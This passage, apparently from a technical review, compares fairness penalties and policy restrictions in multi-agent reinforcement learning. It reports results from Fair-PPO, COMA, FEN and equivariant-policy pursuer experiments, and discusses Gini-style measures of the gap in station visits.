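| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.25 | 105.7 | 6.98 |
| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.10 |
| FEN | 223.2 | 11.76 |

The fairest setting reduced the gap by 22% but treated 35% fewer patients than PPO without a penalty. Another setting was slightly less fair than having no penalty. It is not clear that the penalty caused any of these differences. In the paper's results for conditional statistical parity, PPO without a penalty treated only 63.9 patients a day, although nothing about it should have changed. This change is larger than the difference between the fairest setting and PPO without a penalty, and the tables don't show how much results varied between training runs.

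Their other test was a berry-gathering game in which half of each team could move only every second turn. In this game, a smaller gap generally came with lower rewards. The fairest agents spent much of their time ripening berries, which mostly helps others, while the least fair spent more time eating.

Nguyen and colleagues report averages over 100 runs. In one test, four agents had to share a server. Adding their constraint to COMA, a standard multi-agent algorithm, reduced $H$ from 17.6 to 10.5, while use of the server fell only from 98% to 95%. With FEN, $H$ fell from 10.9 to 7.4 and use rose by one percentage point. Across their tests, they report reductions in $H$ of about 20% to 60%. The outcomes were still far from equal, since the worst-off agent scored at most 0.05 on average and the best-off at least 0.51. With WQMIX, a variant of QMIX, the constraint raised $H$ from 0.05, which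 is almost perfectly equal, to 9.1, but it also raised use of the server from 35% to 78%.

They also tested seven caps on the multiplier, ranging from 2 to 20, in a game where agents that collect more items become faster. Low caps left $H$ high, and raising the cap beyond about 12 to 15 made little further difference. Once the cap was moderately large, it hardly affected the total collected.

### Restricting the policy instead of the reward

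An earlier approach makes agents interchangeable. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, Grupen, Selman and Lee (2022) trained three pursuers to catch an evader for a shared reward. Two pursuers learned to herd the evader towards the third, which made most of the captures. Grupen and colleagues then gave all three the same policy parameters, so that if two pursuers swap places, their actions swap too. They prove that this makes the distribution of rewards independent of which agent is which, as long as the agents are equally capable and equally likely to start in each position.

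Giving all pursuers identical policies requires no record of past captures, but it makes fixed roles impossible. When the pursuers' speed fell below 90% of the evader's, the success rate with identical policies dropped much faster than that of unrestricted pursuers. A softer version lets each agent keep its own policy and penalizes it for acting differently from its teammates in the same state. With moderate penalties, the team stayed successful down to about 70% of the evader's speed and was only slightly less fair. With the largest penalty, it did worse than with identical policies.

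### Whether a canonical penalty exists

Zhang and colleagues knew of no standard penalty for fairness, and a constant penalty would not have worked. But a penalty on the absolute gap in visits was a natural candidate, and Zahavy and colleagues' method of changing the reward from round to round was already available.

A running version of the penalty would also have been feasible in games this small. The gap can take up to 501 values over a run of 250 steps, but capping it at 10 in either direction leaves 21, so the linear program would have been about 21 times as large. As with any other penalty, the resulting policy might still not have been an equilibrium of the original game.

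The newer methods don't fill this role directly, because they equalize rewards or costs. One could apply their statistics to visits instead. For two stations with $N_1$ and $N_2$ visits, the Gini coefficient is

$$\frac{|N_1-N_2|}{2(N_1+N_2)}$$

which is half the difference between the two stations' shares. The gap between groups is also a difference between two numbers in this case, so these two definitions almost coincide, while $H$ is always zero. For Zhang and colleagues' fairness requirement, the absolute gap is therefore close to a standard choice, although the designer still has to decide when to measure it and how much of the past to count. For rewards spread over many agents there is no such agreement, and a penalty baseline has to state which definition of fairness it uses.
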